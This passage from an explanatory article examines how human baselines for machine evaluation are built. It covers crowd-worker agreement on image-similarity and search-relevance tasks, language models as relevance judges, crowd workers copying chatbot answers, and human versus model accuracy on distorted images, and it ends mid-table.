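The published human score also overestimates how well one worker predicts another. The formula treats the five votes as if a researcher drew one, put it back and drew again, so one time in five it compares a vote with itself. For a 4–1 split, it gives 68 per cent, but only six of the ten possible pairs of different workers agree, which is 60 per cent. If the researchers applied the formula to the recorded votes, as they describe, removing the self-comparisons lowers the overall score from 73.9 to (5 × 0.739 −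 1) / 4 = 67.4 per cent. In that case, LPIPS, which scored 70.2 per cent, was already better in 2018 than a fellow worker at predicting a worker's choice.

### Keeping only the unanimous votes

Another way to deal with split votes is to discard the examples that produce them. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) did this in *DreamSim* to build NIGHTS, a dataset that covers larger differences than BAPPS, such as an animal's pose or the layout of a scene. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three related pictures and asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two was more like the third. Over ten rounds of voting, they dropped a set as soon as workers disagreed about it. Each of the 20,019 remaining sets had at least six votes, all for the same picture, and the average was seven.

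Workers earned 50 cents for each batch of 50 comparisons, or about $10 an hour. The total bill of $4,780 would pay for roughly 9,560 batches, though one worker may have done several. The researchers discarded all answers from the roughly one-fifth of participants who failed at least one attention check.

On this test, LPIPS matched the workers' choice 70.7 per cent of the time. DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images, matched it 90.1 per cent of the time without any tuning. DreamSim, which Fu's team built by combining three networks and training them on the workers' votes, scored 96.2 per cent. The test has no split votes, so they cannot explain LPIPS's low score here, though they might on BAPPS.

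People score 100 per cent on NIGHTS by construction, so a measure cannot beat them. But seven matching votes do not prove that everyone agrees. If 80 per cent of people prefer one picture, seven workers will still all agree 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷ + 0.2⁷). Some of the surviving sets are probably like this, so new workers would score below 100 per cent, and possibly below DreamSim. The filter also removed four-fifths of the original sets, so a score on NIGHTS shows how a measure does when people clearly agree but gives little information about how it does on the rest.

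The researchers also had workers compare search results directly. Each worker saw a photograph and five pictures, one retrieved by each of five measures, and picked the picture most similar to the photograph. On a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, workers chose DreamSim's picture 36.8 per cent of the time and that of the runner-up, OpenCLIP, 28.7 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DreamSim would therefore win 36.8 / (36.8 + 28.7), or 56 per cent, of direct contests between the two. This assumes that the other three options do not affect the choice between them, which would be false if, say, one of the others usually retrieved pictures much like OpenCLIP's and took votes mainly from it.

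### Similar in what respect?

Training DreamSim on NIGHTS improved its predictions on BAPPS but worsened them on THINGS, a collection of judgements about kinds of object. People may call two pictures similar because of their colours or because both show a kitchen, and a measure that predicts one judgement may not predict the other.

For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) showed workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific three generated pictures and asked them to pick the odd one out in a given aspect, such as a dog's pose, the lighting or the background. Workers could also answer "can't tell". The dataset has more than a million votes on 24,342 sets of pictures. The researchers compared several systems with the votes on 2,000 sets reserved for testing. Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

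| | Sees two pictures at a time | Sees all three |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | – |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Models trained on the new votes | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Human consensus | – | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim do badly partly because they give the same answer whatever the question. Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models fall well short of people. But their human figure, like Zhang's, is the chance that two votes drawn at random from those on the same question match, and the same vote can be drawn twice. The test set has an average of 4.7 votes per question, and removing the self-comparisons lowers the human figure to about 59 per cent. By this estimate, Gemini predicts a person's answer about as well as another person does when it sees two pictures at a time, and somewhat better when it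 sees all three, as the workers did, while the trained models do better still.

On a second test, which used the output of 17 image-processing programs, the trained model scored 79.3 per cent and people about 89, a wider gap than before. The researchers had only 3.4 votes per question and had dropped ties, so this human figure is even harder to interpret. A fairer comparison would set aside one worker at a time and test whether the machine or another worker better predicts that person's answer.

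Some researchers do calculate the ceiling from the majority answer. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) averages the share of people who gave the most popular answer, which is the best score any system could get. Only one person had seen each set of pictures, so the researchers pooled answers to sets that showed the same categories. This may put the ceiling too low, since two pictures of a dog can differ in ways that change the answer. One model's accuracy rose from 59.8 to 68.7 per cent when it took account of the other pictures on the screen.

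A model that agrees well with people on one kind of judgement may not agree with them on another. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models four tasks for which human data already existed, including picking the odd one out of three colours and naming objects from their silhouettes. The correlation between the models' rankings on any two tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. On the silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than the ten people who had taken the test, but only four of them matched people's error consistency, and the other 30 made noticeably different mistakes from people.

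### Grading search results

Comparing every pair of web pages for every search would take too many votes, so requesters usually ask workers to grade pages one at a time. A common scale is 0 for not relevant, 1 for relevant and 2 for highly relevant. A formula then turns the grades into a score for the search engine. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, is one of the most widely used formulas, and it gives a higher score to engines that put the best pages first.

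The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, includes the test query "hubble telescope achievements". According to the conference's notes, the searcher wants scientific achievements, not pages that discuss only the telescope's faults and repairs. Suppose engine A returns four pages for this query. Calculating the score involves dividing each page's grade by a discount, the base-2 logarithm of one plus the page's position.

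| Position | Page | Grade | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News story that mentions one discovery | 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Survey of the telescope's discoveries | 2 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 3 | Account of the repairs | 0 | log₂ 4 = 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Biography of an astronomer who used it | 1 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 | 0.43 |

The contributions add up to a discounted cumulative gain of 2.69. The best possible order, with grades 2, 1, 1 and 0, would give 2 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0 = 3.13. Dividing 2.69 by 3.13 gives an nDCG of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

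Many researchers replace each grade *g* with 2*ᵍ* − 1, which makes a highly relevant page worth three times as much as a relevant one. The same list then scores 0.80. In a real test, the best possible order includes every page that assessors have graded for the query, so an engine also loses points for missing a good page.

Suppose engine B returns the same four pages but puts the account of the repairs first, followed by the survey, the news story and the biography. Its nDCG is 0.70, so engine A is better. A crowd worker who sees only the words of the query might well think the repairs were an achievement and give that page a 2. With that grade, engine A scores 0.88 and engine B scores a perfect 1.00.

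### Crowd workers and other assessors

The person who did a search is the best judge of its results. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from several groups of workers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with careful feedback from real searchers. Lightly trained crowd workers agreed least with the searchers, while better trained and more closely supervised labellers agreed more. The difference in training can be large. Google, for example, gives its raters more than 170 pages of guidelines.

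As with the misleading photographs, extra votes do not correct a mistake that most workers share. A person who types the name of a bank usually wants the bank's own website, but a worker who doesn't realise this may give high grades to articles about the bank. Thomas and colleagues point out that a search engine tuned on these grades will handle such searches badly.

Crowd grades can still be good enough to compare search systems. In *Repeatable and Reliable Search System Evaluation Using Crowdsourcing*, Blanco, Halpin and colleagues (2011) had workers grade the results of systems that look up facts about people, places and things. The workers' grades ranked the systems much as expert judges' grades did, and the researchers got similar results when they repeated the exercise later.

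### Why the order of systems can survive disagreement

Experts also disagree with each other about relevance. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 1998) compared rankings of search systems based on different assessors' judgements of TREC documents. The assessors differed substantially over which documents were relevant, but the resulting rankings were very similar.

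Averaging explains much of this. A single misjudged page reversed the order of engines A and B on the Hubble query, but a similar mistake on another query may help engine A. If such mistakes typically shift the difference between two engines by 0.16 on a query and favour neither engine, the average difference over 250 queries shifts by only about 0.16 / √250 = 0.01, which is too little to reverse a lead of 0.10.

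A lead of 0.01 is not safe, and the best systems in a competition may be that close together. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of stability, can stay high even when the top systems change places. It takes the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. Thirty systems make 435 pairs, of which only ten are among the top five. If new judgements reversed the order of the top five and changed nothing else, tau would still be (425 − 10) / 435 = 0.95. Most readers would take that as near-perfect agreement, although the winner had dropped to fifth place. Thomas's team therefore used a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, because an experimenter may look seriously at only the top three or four systems.

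Averaging also fails when the mistakes favour one kind of system. If workers give high grades to any page that repeats the words of the query, an engine that matches words will score too high on query after query. Adding queries makes the result more precise but does not remove the bias. The stability Voorhees found is good evidence that ordinary differences of opinion between trained assessors do little harm, but it does not show that a group with a shared misunderstanding would produce the same ranking.

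### Language models as relevance judges

At Bing, Thomas and colleagues used feedback from real searchers to choose a language model and the wording of its instructions, then had the model label pages in bulk. Its labels matched the searchers' preferences better than those of any human group in the study, but a fair test needs feedback that played no part in choosing the instructions. The researchers also report that, in their experience, the model was cheaper, faster and more reliable than crowd workers. They worked for Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in cheaper labels.

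The researchers ran a second test on a public TREC collection, whose assessors had made up the queries themselves and so knew what they were looking for. They had GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available, label 3,000 query-document pairs using 32 versions of the instructions. With the plainest version, chance-corrected agreement with the assessors on whether a document was relevant was 0.38. Adding only the sentence "you are a search quality rater evaluating the relevance of web pages" lowered it to 0.32, although the researchers had expected it to help. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also had unpredictable effects. A requester therefore needs some reliable human labels to find out which wording works.

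An early analysis of a TREC competition by Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) strongly implied that language models could replace human assessors. Clarke and Dietz (2024) reply in *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that this conclusion does not withstand scrutiny. They point out that Faggioli and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence almost two years earlier, and that nobody had since addressed their concerns.

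The main objection is that the scoring can become circular. Search engines now use language models to rank pages, and the same model may also grade the results. Suppose a model rates the account of the Hubble repairs as highly relevant. An engine built on that model puts the page first, as engine B did, and gets a perfect 1.00 when the model grades the results. Engine A, which serves the searcher better, gets 0.88. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) makes the related argument that a model's grades limit how good a system can appear. If those grades are the answer key, the model itself counts as the perfect search engine, and a system that judges relevance better can only lose points where it differs from the model.

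The same problem arose when the majority vote scored 100 per cent against a key made from its own answers, but here it may be harder to notice. Suppose a model's grades put last year's search engines in the same order as human grades. This supports trusting the model's grades for those engines, but it is much weaker evidence for trusting its grades of a new engine that uses the judging model, or that its makers have tuned to get high grades from it, because none of last year's engines had this advantage.

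Models can also grade too generously. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) showed that models can be fooled into labelling a document as relevant, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) is about overrating. Even a model that is equally generous to every engine can hide a difference between engines. If it gives irrelevant pages a 1 and grades all other pages correctly, engines A and B both score 0.90 on the Hubble query.

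The objections do not refute the results from Bing, because real searchers supplied the standard and the model could not score well merely by matching its own judgments. The objections remain open, though, since Thomas's team kept the human feedback and used it to choose the model. The evidence supports using a model instead of lightly trained crowd workers for bulk grading, as long as people who know what the searcher wanted keep checking a sample. Those checks are most needed when the search engine and the judge use the same model.

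Comparing a model judge's scores with human scores is a useful check only if the human scores measure the right thing. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers usually defend a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ones, without asking whether the human scores meet that condition. They looked at three studies that tested models against human ratings of the fluency of summaries. The original raters had compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. The models instead rated one summary at a time or compared two, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one study gave them no definition of fluency. A high correlation would show that the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together, but the models and the people had done different tasks.

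Crowd labels cause the same difficulty in search. Crowd workers may be wrong about the Hubble repairs, so a model can be right when it disagrees with them and wrong when it agrees. Workers who secretly use a language model make the comparison even less reliable, because the model is then partly compared with itself. *Judging the Judges* (2025) provides relevance judgements generated by language models, which researchers can use to look for mistakes that several models share. To tell whether a shared answer is a mistake, they still need a label from someone who knew what the search was for.

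## Who is answering: the worker pool, its checks and its use of AI

Crowd workers choose their own tasks, so a baseline depends on who is online when the task appears, who qualifies for it, and who thinks it pays enough.

### Who takes the task

Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 registered workers in over 200 countries, but on any given day a requester reached only a small, unrepresentative part of that pool. Kauffman says companies marketed crowd work to single parents, caregivers, people with disabilities and others who had trouble finding conventional jobs.

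The time a survey opens can greatly change who answers it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. US residents made up 61 per cent of Prolific's active workers in those countries but 24 per cent of the sample. UK residents made up 32 per cent of the workers but 71 per cent of the sample, partly because the survey opened during the British morning. The survey also underrepresented workers with fewer than 100 approved submissions.

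A task's title can also affect who signs up. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited people on Prolific under the heading "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", which probably attracted people who already knew the subject. It also cites earlier evidence that Prolific participants know more about technology than the general public. That knowledge could affect how they rate a computer-generated picture, though it may make little difference to whether they can recognise a cat.

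### Pay, rejection and approval records

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned a median of $2.54 an hour, according to a 2018 analysis that *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites. About a fifth of tasks were open only to people with a minimum number of approved tasks, and these paid a median of $4.14. Newcomers therefore had to do a lot of badly paid work before they could qualify for them.

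A common minimum was 5,000 approved tasks. Workers on Reddit reported taking from a month to a year to reach it, with a median of 2.25 months. At 20 hours a week, the median is almost 200 hours of work, or 140 seconds per task. This estimate is rough because it comes from a handful of forum posts.

Requesters also filtered workers by approval rate, so rejections could limit which tasks a worker could take. If one requester rejects 50 of a worker's 1,000 completed tasks and the rest are approved, the worker's approval rate is 95 per cent. Getting back to 99 per cent takes another 4,000 tasks without a rejection, or about 156 hours at 140 seconds each. This gives workers a reason to be careful, but also to avoid tasks with unclear instructions. If they suspect that a requester rejects unusual answers, the safest choice is the answer they expect most other people to give, which would raise agreement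 without making the labels more accurate.

The 2021 study tested the filters by giving two language tasks to workers with different records. The harder task was to mark every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document. In every group with an approval rate below 99 per cent, fewer than a quarter of workers reached the researchers' standard. Above that rate, groups with more approved tasks did better. The easier task was to rate how positive a sentence was. Workers with low approval rates again did poorly, but results did not improve steadily with the number of approved tasks.

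Each group had only about 15 workers, so if half of a group did well, the true success rate might be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. Selection also continued after the filter, because workers could give a task back and lose only their time. On the harder task, 216 people finished and 657 opened it and gave it back. More people gave it back in the groups that did best, so experienced workers may have scored well partly because those who would have struggled left. The study concludes that requesters could lower the minimum from 5,000 tasks to 2,500 with little loss of quality. It also recommends a short paid trial open to nearly everyone, followed by an invitation to those who do well.

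An approval-rate filter is much less useful on Prolific. Requesters approved 99.7 per cent of the ordinary submissions that Sehgal's team examined. At that rate, a typical worker with 1,000 submissions would have about three rejections, so a minimum of 98 per cent would exclude hardly anyone.

### Inattention

Workers with excellent records can still be careless, as the failed attention checks in the search for summary graders showed.

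In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey on both platforms about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They admitted only workers in the United States with approval rates above 98 per cent. In a version for Mechanical Turk that blocked copying and pasting, 29 per cent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

Attention checks also catch fewer people now that a chatbot can pass them. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tested answered their comprehension question correctly, but only 67 per cent of the participants who seemed to be using a chatbot did, compared with 91 per cent of the others. The suspected chatbot users may have had the chatbot write their longer answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. If so, a person who cheats on written questions may spoil a visual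 task by clicking at random.

### Language models in written answers

The first well-known estimate of chatbot use by crowd workers dates from June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words, and collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. To judge whether a person or ChatGPT had written each one, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and on summaries by ChatGPT. It was 99 per cent accurate on examples outside its training data.

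The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries as more likely machine-written than human-written, and 15 as machine-written with at least 98 per cent probability. From these counts, the researchers estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries. Keystroke records gave the estimate some support, since they showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. But the sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

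A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated language model use at 33 to 35 per cent. They then tried to prevent it, with 720 new participants. Estimated use was 28 per cent with no restrictions and 16 per cent when they asked people directly not to use a language model and either blocked copying or showed the abstract as an image. Self-reports were unreliable, as only 11 of 31 participants with near-certain signs of use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page in the answer, admitted it.

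Later figures vary widely. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. Their own survey of 155 researchers, published in June 2026, found that 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds had seen answers they attributed to language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60 per cent. The survey counts researchers who noticed such answers, so it does not measure how many workers use language models. A researcher who noticed one case in ten years counts the same as one who sees it every week, and others may have missed it.

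The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak signs of AI use, most often a style that sounded like AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of them. But the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey were, if anything, slower, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. When they suspected a language model, 57 per cent of the researchers excluded the answers, while 14 per cent kept at least some without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

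Sehgal's team observed the behaviour directly by persuading 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and Prolific records. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. The team looked for chats that took place during a task and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answers. ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1 per cent, with no detectable increase over time.

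This conflicts less with the higher figures than it seems to. About 68 per cent of these workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but most did so rarely. The 21 heaviest users made 64 per cent of the assisted submissions, and even they used ChatGPT on only about 6 per cent of their work. Workers could still use it far more than average on a tedious writing task.

The true rate on Prolific could be higher than 1 per cent, because three-quarters of the 408 also used other chatbots, which the researchers could not observe. It could also be lower, because the study did not include Prolific workers who seldom use ChatGPT. Payment decisions did little to discourage the practice, since requesters approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions. These included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI.

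The situation on Mechanical Turk was much worse by 2025. Xu and Malkin looked for participants who copied survey text and pasted in something from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or said they had used AI. They found these signs in 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Of the 49 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

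### How copied answers distort a baseline

Xu and Malkin also asked, "What's the shape of a red ball?" Most participants who showed no sign of using a chatbot answered "round" or "circle", while 80 per cent of the suspected users said it was a sphere. A study of how people describe shapes would get different results depending on how many participants had asked a chatbot.

When some crowd workers use AI to answer, a machine compared with them is partly being compared with another machine of the same kind. Suppose people without AI get 70 per cent of a test right and a model gets 90 per cent. If a fifth of the workers copy the model's answers, the measured "human" score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74 per cent, and the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the model were less accurate than people, copying would lower the measured human score.

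When workers are asked for their preferences, those who copy the model's answers always make it look more accurate than it is. If the model predicts 60 per cent of the choices people make unaided, and a fifth of the workers copy it, it will appear to predict 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68 per cent.

Workers who copy the model can damage an answer key even more. If unaided workers label a misleading picture correctly 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five is right 68 per cent of the time. But if the model labels the picture wrongly and each worker has a one-in-five chance of copying its answer, each worker is right only 48 per cent of the time and the majority 46 per cent. Because each worker's accuracy is now below one half, collecting more answers makes the key worse. The model's wrong label will then often be scored as correct.

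### Quick visual choices

Most of this evidence concerns writing. None of these studies measured how often workers ask a chatbot which of two pictures looks sharper or whether a photograph shows a dog.

The closest evidence comes from Sehgal and his co-authors, who found that about 53 per cent of the assisted submissions, or about 0.5 per cent of all submissions, involved an answer from a fixed range, such as a choice, rating or number. But this category also includes quiz questions and opinion scales, and the researchers did not report visual tasks separately.

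Workers probably copy from chatbots less on quick visual tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers who compared damaged image patches took about three seconds per judgement, which is less time than it takes to send a screenshot to a chatbot and read the reply. A chatbot could save a lot of effort for someone spending an hour identifying snakes. In Sehgal's data, ChatGPT use was more common on longer and better-paid tasks.

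Software that controls a web browser could eliminate the time this takes. Xu and Malkin found no participants using such agents in 2025. When they tried several, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer a survey meant for people. Sehgal's paper cites a 2026 estimate that agents working without human involvement make up no more than 1 per cent of respondents on most platforms. Requesters cannot rely on this continuing.

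Copying is also harder to detect when the answer is a click, because there is no writing style to examine. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended questions. A requester can record how long a worker spends on each picture and when they leave the page, but Xu and Malkin found that leaving the page was weak evidence of copying on its own, since people do it for many reasons. A requester can also run popular models on the same pictures and check whether a worker's mistakes match one model's mistakes more closely than they match other workers' mistakes.

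### Scoring workers without an answer key

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a more formal version of this idea for tasks with fixed choices. Simple agreement cannot expose workers who copy the same model, because they also agree with each other. The method therefore checks whether workers agree in ways that the model's answers do not explain.

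The requester first has a model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Suppose workers choose the left or right picture in each pair, and the model chose "left" for ten pairs. Two honest workers, A and B, both choose left on six of these pairs and right on three. On the last pair, A chooses left and B chooses right, so they agree on 90 per cent of the pairs.

The requester then subtracts the agreement expected if A's and B's answers had nothing to do with the particular pictures. To find it, the requester compares A's answer on one pair with B's answer on another, drawn at random from the ten. A chose left 70 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, so these answers match 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 per cent of the time. Subtracting this from their actual agreement gives a score of 0.36 on this group. Workers C and D copy the model and choose left every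 time.

| Workers | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on questions drawn at random | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, both honest | 90% | 54% | 0.36 |
| B, honest, and C, who copies | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| C and D, who both copy | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The requester does the same for the questions on which the model chose "right", then averages the two results, weighted by group size. This is the same subtraction as in Cohen's kappa, but done separately for each answer the model gave. With more than two options, the method first estimates from the data which pairs of answers count as agreeing.

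The method assumes that the requester's model resembles the one the workers used. It also assumes that, after accounting for that model's answers, two honest workers' responses still have more in common than those of two copiers, or of a copier and an honest worker. The main guarantee covers only simple cheating, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. Someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer may escape detection. The calculation also treats workers and questions as broadly interchangeable, although some workers may have had harder questions.

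To test the method, the researchers added simulated cheaters to four existing sets of labels. Three recorded whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and the fourth recorded preferences between two chatbots' answers. On the preference data, the method scored an honest worker above a cheater 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent without the model's answers and 68 per cent for Dawid and Skene's method. On the comments, the method beat the best alternative by only one to two points.

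Older methods work well when there are few copiers or when the copiers all use different models, because they then stand out from the other workers. The tests involved only text, the cheaters were artificial, and some of the supposedly honest workers may have cheated too. A high score shows only that a worker's judgement was probably human, not that it was correct.

### After Mechanical Turk

*Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Amazon would stop accepting new customers for the service on 30 July. Amazon said at the time that the change would not affect existing users, but by late August it had decided to close the service on 30 September. According to Kauffman, most of the workers she encountered heard about the closure from each other, and Amazon's email reached them on 27 August, about a month before their income stopped.

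According to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve work and pay bonuses, and can consult their transaction history until 28 January 2027. After that, anyone checking how a baseline was paid for will depend on the requester's own records.

Nobody can now repeat the CIFAR-10 labelling or the judgements of damaged images on the platform that produced them. Judging by Xu and Malkin's results, a repeat in 2025 would already have reached a very different crowd. One advantage of the older answers is that workers gave them before ChatGPT existed.

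Prolific is the obvious replacement for Mechanical Turk in many academic studies, but there is little evidence on how their workers differ. In the 2023 summary tasks, 89 per cent of submissions on Mechanical Turk involved pasting, compared with 53 per cent on Prolific, although the estimates of language-model use were similar. By 2025, the gap in suspected language-model use was very large. Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk participants were also younger than those on Prolific. These comparisons involved writing and a survey about drones, so they do not show whether the two groups would label photographs differently.

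A researcher who moves an old test to Prolific changes the workers, the pay and the date at the same time, so any change in the human score is hard to explain. A partial remedy is to mix some of the original pictures in with the new ones, as Recht's team did for ImageNetV2. If the new crowd answers the original pictures differently from the old one, the researcher can estimate how much of the change comes from the crowd and how much from the new pictures. This works only if the original requester kept or published the individual answers and used instructions that others can reproduce.

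## Distorted and unfamiliar images: when workers can no longer tell

Even careful, honest workers can only report what they can see. Nearly all of them will click "dog" for a clear photograph of a dog. If a researcher adds a little visual noise, a few will make mistakes, and with enough noise everyone will be guessing. Agreement falls along with accuracy, because people who can't see the dog choose many different labels.

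Suppose workers choose from 16 categories, err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other 15. If each worker is right with probability *a*, two workers give the same answer with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)²/15.

| Each worker is right | Two workers agree |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 81% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 6.25% (guessing) | 6.25% |

In the bottom row, the answers contain no information about the picture. The requester can at least tell from the low agreement that something is wrong, but may get no such warning with deliberately deceptive images.

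Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike those a system was trained on. People have no fixed training set, so for them the term means an image unlike those they recognise easily. Most of the evidence here on how people identify objects in such images comes from laboratory studies in which small groups of participants each judged hundreds of images or more, so it does not directly show how well crowd workers would do.

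### Where the answer key comes from

If workers can't recognise a distorted image, their majority vote can't supply the correct label. Researchers instead use the label the photograph had before they distorted it. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) started with labelled ImageNet photographs and grouped the detailed categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car and chair. A photograph of a German shepherd keeps the label "dog" however much noise covers it and whatever the people tested answer.

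A machine can therefore beat people on this kind of test, which would be impossible if their majority vote were the answer key. If five workers guess at random among 16 categories, the chance that at least one picks the right label is 28 per cent. A key made from their votes would be wrong on most of the pictures, and a machine that could still recognise the dogs would get a low score.

The answer key inherits ImageNet's labelling errors, but many of them don't matter because the categories are broad, so a terrier with the wrong breed name still counts as a dog. The key also records what was in the original photograph, even if distortion has hidden it. Someone who correctly concludes that they can't tell what a square of pure noise shows still has to pick one of 16 labels, and will probably be marked wrong. On heavily distorted pictures, the score therefore measures how much people can recover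 about the original.

### From a human lead to a machine lead

In the 2018 experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then saw a pattern of noise, and then clicked one of the 16 categories. The researchers kept the display short because the networks they were testing process an image in a single pass, whereas the brain can process it repeatedly. More viewing time might have raised the human scores, as it did in HumanVQA. The experiments covered 12 kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials, with five or six people for most distortions.

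People and three well-known networks did about equally well when the researchers changed only the colours. People were slightly better on low-contrast pictures and much better on blurred, rotated or noisy ones. When the noise was strong, one network, ResNet-152, labelled almost every image a bottle, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories.

When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on one kind of distortion, the networks beat people by a large margin on that distortion. But a network trained on pictures with scattered black and white dots did no better than guessing on pictures in which every pixel was made randomly lighter or darker, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two got only 11 to 14 per cent right on the missing one, while a network trained on that distortion got more than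 70 per cent. A machine's score on distorted pictures is therefore a poor guide to how it handles new ones unless the researcher knows which distortions it was trained on.

The human lead did not last. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, for a total of 85,120 human trials. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. More training data helped more than a better design did, and Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was well ahead of people overall. People remained more accurate on five sets:

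- sketches
- silhouettes
- outlines
- blurred pictures
- objects with the surface texture of something else

It was unclear how much of this progress would carry over to a new distortion, because models trained on hundreds of millions of web images have probably seen many blurred and grainy photographs.

### Six distortions made to be new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, looked through LAION, a huge collection of web images used to train many models, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage as a standard robustness test. They therefore designed six distortions that would be rare on the web, each at five strengths:

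- **Mosaic:** small photographs of matching colour replace the tiles of the picture.
- **Vertical lines:** short, bent line segments replace the picture's details.
- **Glitched:** parts of the picture shift sideways and its colours no longer line up.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes:** circles, stars and other figures cover the picture.
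- **Stickers:** patches cut from other photographs cover it.

They applied these to ImageNet photographs, after removing any that showed objects from more than one of the test's 16 categories. Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures in a darkened laboratory, 11,400 trials in all. They had 2.5 seconds to look and two seconds to choose, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The model scores below are the highest among the 18 models the researchers report in detail.

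| | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best person was still ahead of the models on mosaics and, by half a point, on glitched pictures. Neither lead is certain, because each student saw only two of the distortions, with 300 pictures of each, so a score near 58 per cent could be off by about five points either way. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the models' leads on the checkerboard and geometric shapes.

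Li and her co-authors also give an overall score of 55.2 per cent for the "best human observer", but this is an average of the six best scores in the table, as nobody took the whole test. The best single model averaged 67.5 per cent and the average person 47.0. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1 and 50.2 per cent, both above the average person.

### Information that people miss

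Low scores could mean that a distortion has destroyed all the useful information in a picture. To test this, Li and colleagues took a model trained on ordinary images and trained it further on more than 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions. They then retested it on the original test pictures, which were not among these photographs.

| | Before extra training | After extra training | Best person |
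|---|---|---|---|
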